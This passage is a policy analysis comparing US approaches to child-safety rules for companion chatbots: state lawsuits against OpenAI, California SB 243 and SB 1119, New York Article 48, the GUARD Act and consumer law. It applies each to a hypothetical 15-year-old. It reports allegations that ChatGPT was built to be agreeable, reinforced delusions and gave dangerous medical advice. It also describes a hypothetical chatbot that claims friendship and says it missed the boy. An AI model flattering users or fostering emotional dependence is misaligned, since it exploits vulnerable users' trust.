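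On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users trust it, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

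On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an earlier Kentucky case as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. New York uses this approach too. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June for a coalition of 42 states.

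Consumer law is already in force, and states can use it against behaviour that legislators did not think to list. But enforcement is slow and targets one company at a time. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, cites Meta's $18 billion settlement of August 2026 as a sign that coordinated state suits can work. That settlement came about three years after 42 attorneys general sued Meta, and its safety measures bound only Meta. OpenAI similarly said, in response to the October suits, that it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry.

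The table compares the five approaches.

| Approach | Covered products | Age check | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty or damages | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs | None | Disclose AI and refer users in crisis | Injured people | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, if greater | 1 January 2026 |
| New York Article 48 | Most conversational generative AI | Required before offering banned features | Keep twelve features from minors and unchecked users | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages | 1 January 2027 |
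| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | Device or app store signal, or protections for everyone | Assess risks, prevent 14 behaviours, offer parental controls, pass through audits | Prosecutors and harmed children | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional, for each violation | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| GUARD Act (bill) | AI companions, with disclosure rules for other chatbots | Required, linked to identity | Keep minors off companions | Federal prosecutors, for its crimes | Criminal penalties for the worst conduct | 180 days after enactment, as introduced |
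| Existing consumer law | Any consumer product | None | Avoid deceptive or unfair practices | State attorneys general | Varies by state | In force |

The GUARD Act's start date comes from BillTrack50's summary of the first version, and senators may have changed it since.

### One teenager under each approach

Suppose a 15-year-old boy talks to a chatbot called Sam from 9 to 11:30 p.m. every night. The app presents Sam as his friend. Sam remembers what happened at school yesterday and says it missed him. When he signed up, the boy told the app he was 25.

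Under SB 243 very little would change. The operator doesn't know that he is a minor, so it owes him only what it owes an adult, which is a notice that Sam is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and a referral to a crisis service if he mentions suicide. Even if he had given his real age, he would never see a break reminder, because he stops half an hour before the first one is due. The law also allows the friendship itself, which might be what worries his parents most.

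Under New York's ban, the operator can't accept the boy's word that he is 25, so he gets a restricted version of Sam until he passes an age check. That version may not call itself his friend, claim to have missed him or bring up yesterday's troubles. But Article 48 sets no time limit and requires no parental controls, so he could talk to it until 4 a.m. without his parents finding out. If a face scan wrongly passed him as an adult, he would get the unrestricted version.

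The effect of SB 1119 would depend on who set up his phone. If his mother entered his real age, the app should receive it and treat him as a child, whatever age he typed when he signed up. His sessions would end after an hour, and his daily total would fall from two and a half hours to two. Sam would not keep most of what he had told it. The operator would have to take reasonable measures to stop Sam from claiming emotions or encouraging him to rely on it for emotional support, but the list of things to prevent doesn't clearly include the label "AI friend". If he had set up the phone himself with a false age, the app might treat him as an adult.

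The two-hour limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so he could spend the rest of his evening on a rival app. The limit would hardly affect most teenagers. OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, though a small group could still be using it very heavily. His mother could also lift the time limits and restore Sam's memory. That is reasonable if she knows her son well, but it doesn't protect a child whose parent changes the settings just to end an argument.

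The GUARD Act would remove Sam entirely, as long as the app met the revised definition of a companion and the age check worked. No other approach deals with this app as thoroughly. Its weakness is that the boy might then ask a general assistant to play Sam, and that assistant might fall outside the definition. If it did, the companion ban would not stop the role-play, though the assistant would still have to tell him that it was not human.

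Consumer law would not change anything for him tonight. An attorney general could sue the operator and eventually obtain an order that went further than any of these statutes. The case would be strongest if the app had presented Sam as human. If the app had always made clear that Sam was AI, the state would have to argue that the design was unfair rather than deceptive, and he might be an adult before a court decided.

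New York's law does the most to address the friendship in this example, while California's second law does the most to address the hours spent chatting. The two could work well together in a state that combined New York's age check with California's time limits, safety exception for memory and narrower wording on flattery.

### The complaint about a patchwork

By LaCasse's count, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. California and New York were already among them, so the laws they adopted in September and October don't raise the total. Other governors may have signed bills since July, so the total for December is at least 12.

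The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that these laws could become a patchwork that is hard to follow and still fails to protect children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But most bills never become law, so the number of states with laws is a better measure of the regulation companies face.

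The complaint is weaker for rules on what chatbots may say, because neither law seems to require anything that the other forbids. An operator could build one version for teenagers in both New York and California that doesn't claim to have emotions, flatter users or remember earlier sessions, and that limits use to two hours a day. But teenagers in both states would then get the stricter rule on every point. A small company that couldn't reliably tell where its users were might apply the same rules nationwide, so New York's restrictions, including those on praise, would also affect children in other states.

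A company that offers romantic characters to adults can rely on a device's age signal in California, but a signal based only on what the user typed isn't enough in New York, so the company would need a second system to check the same person's age. This duplication does little for children, and large companies can absorb the cost far more easily than small ones. A single national standard for age checks would remove most of the duplication, even if Congress left states free to decide what chatbots may do.

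The argument for letting states pass different laws is that nobody yet knows which approach works. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, Bloomberg Government reports. A national rule written that autumn would probably have followed California's SB 243, the newest example at the time. California replaced part of that law within a year. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the New York and California laws could both become models when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

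California is better prepared than New York to measure the results of its law. Its operators will have to report crisis referrals, publish summaries of their audits and test whether children and parents can find the safety controls. New York's Article 48 doesn't require operators to publish anything about how their chatbots behave or how many minors get past their age checks, so legislators elsewhere may have trouble finding out whether its approach protects teenagers better.
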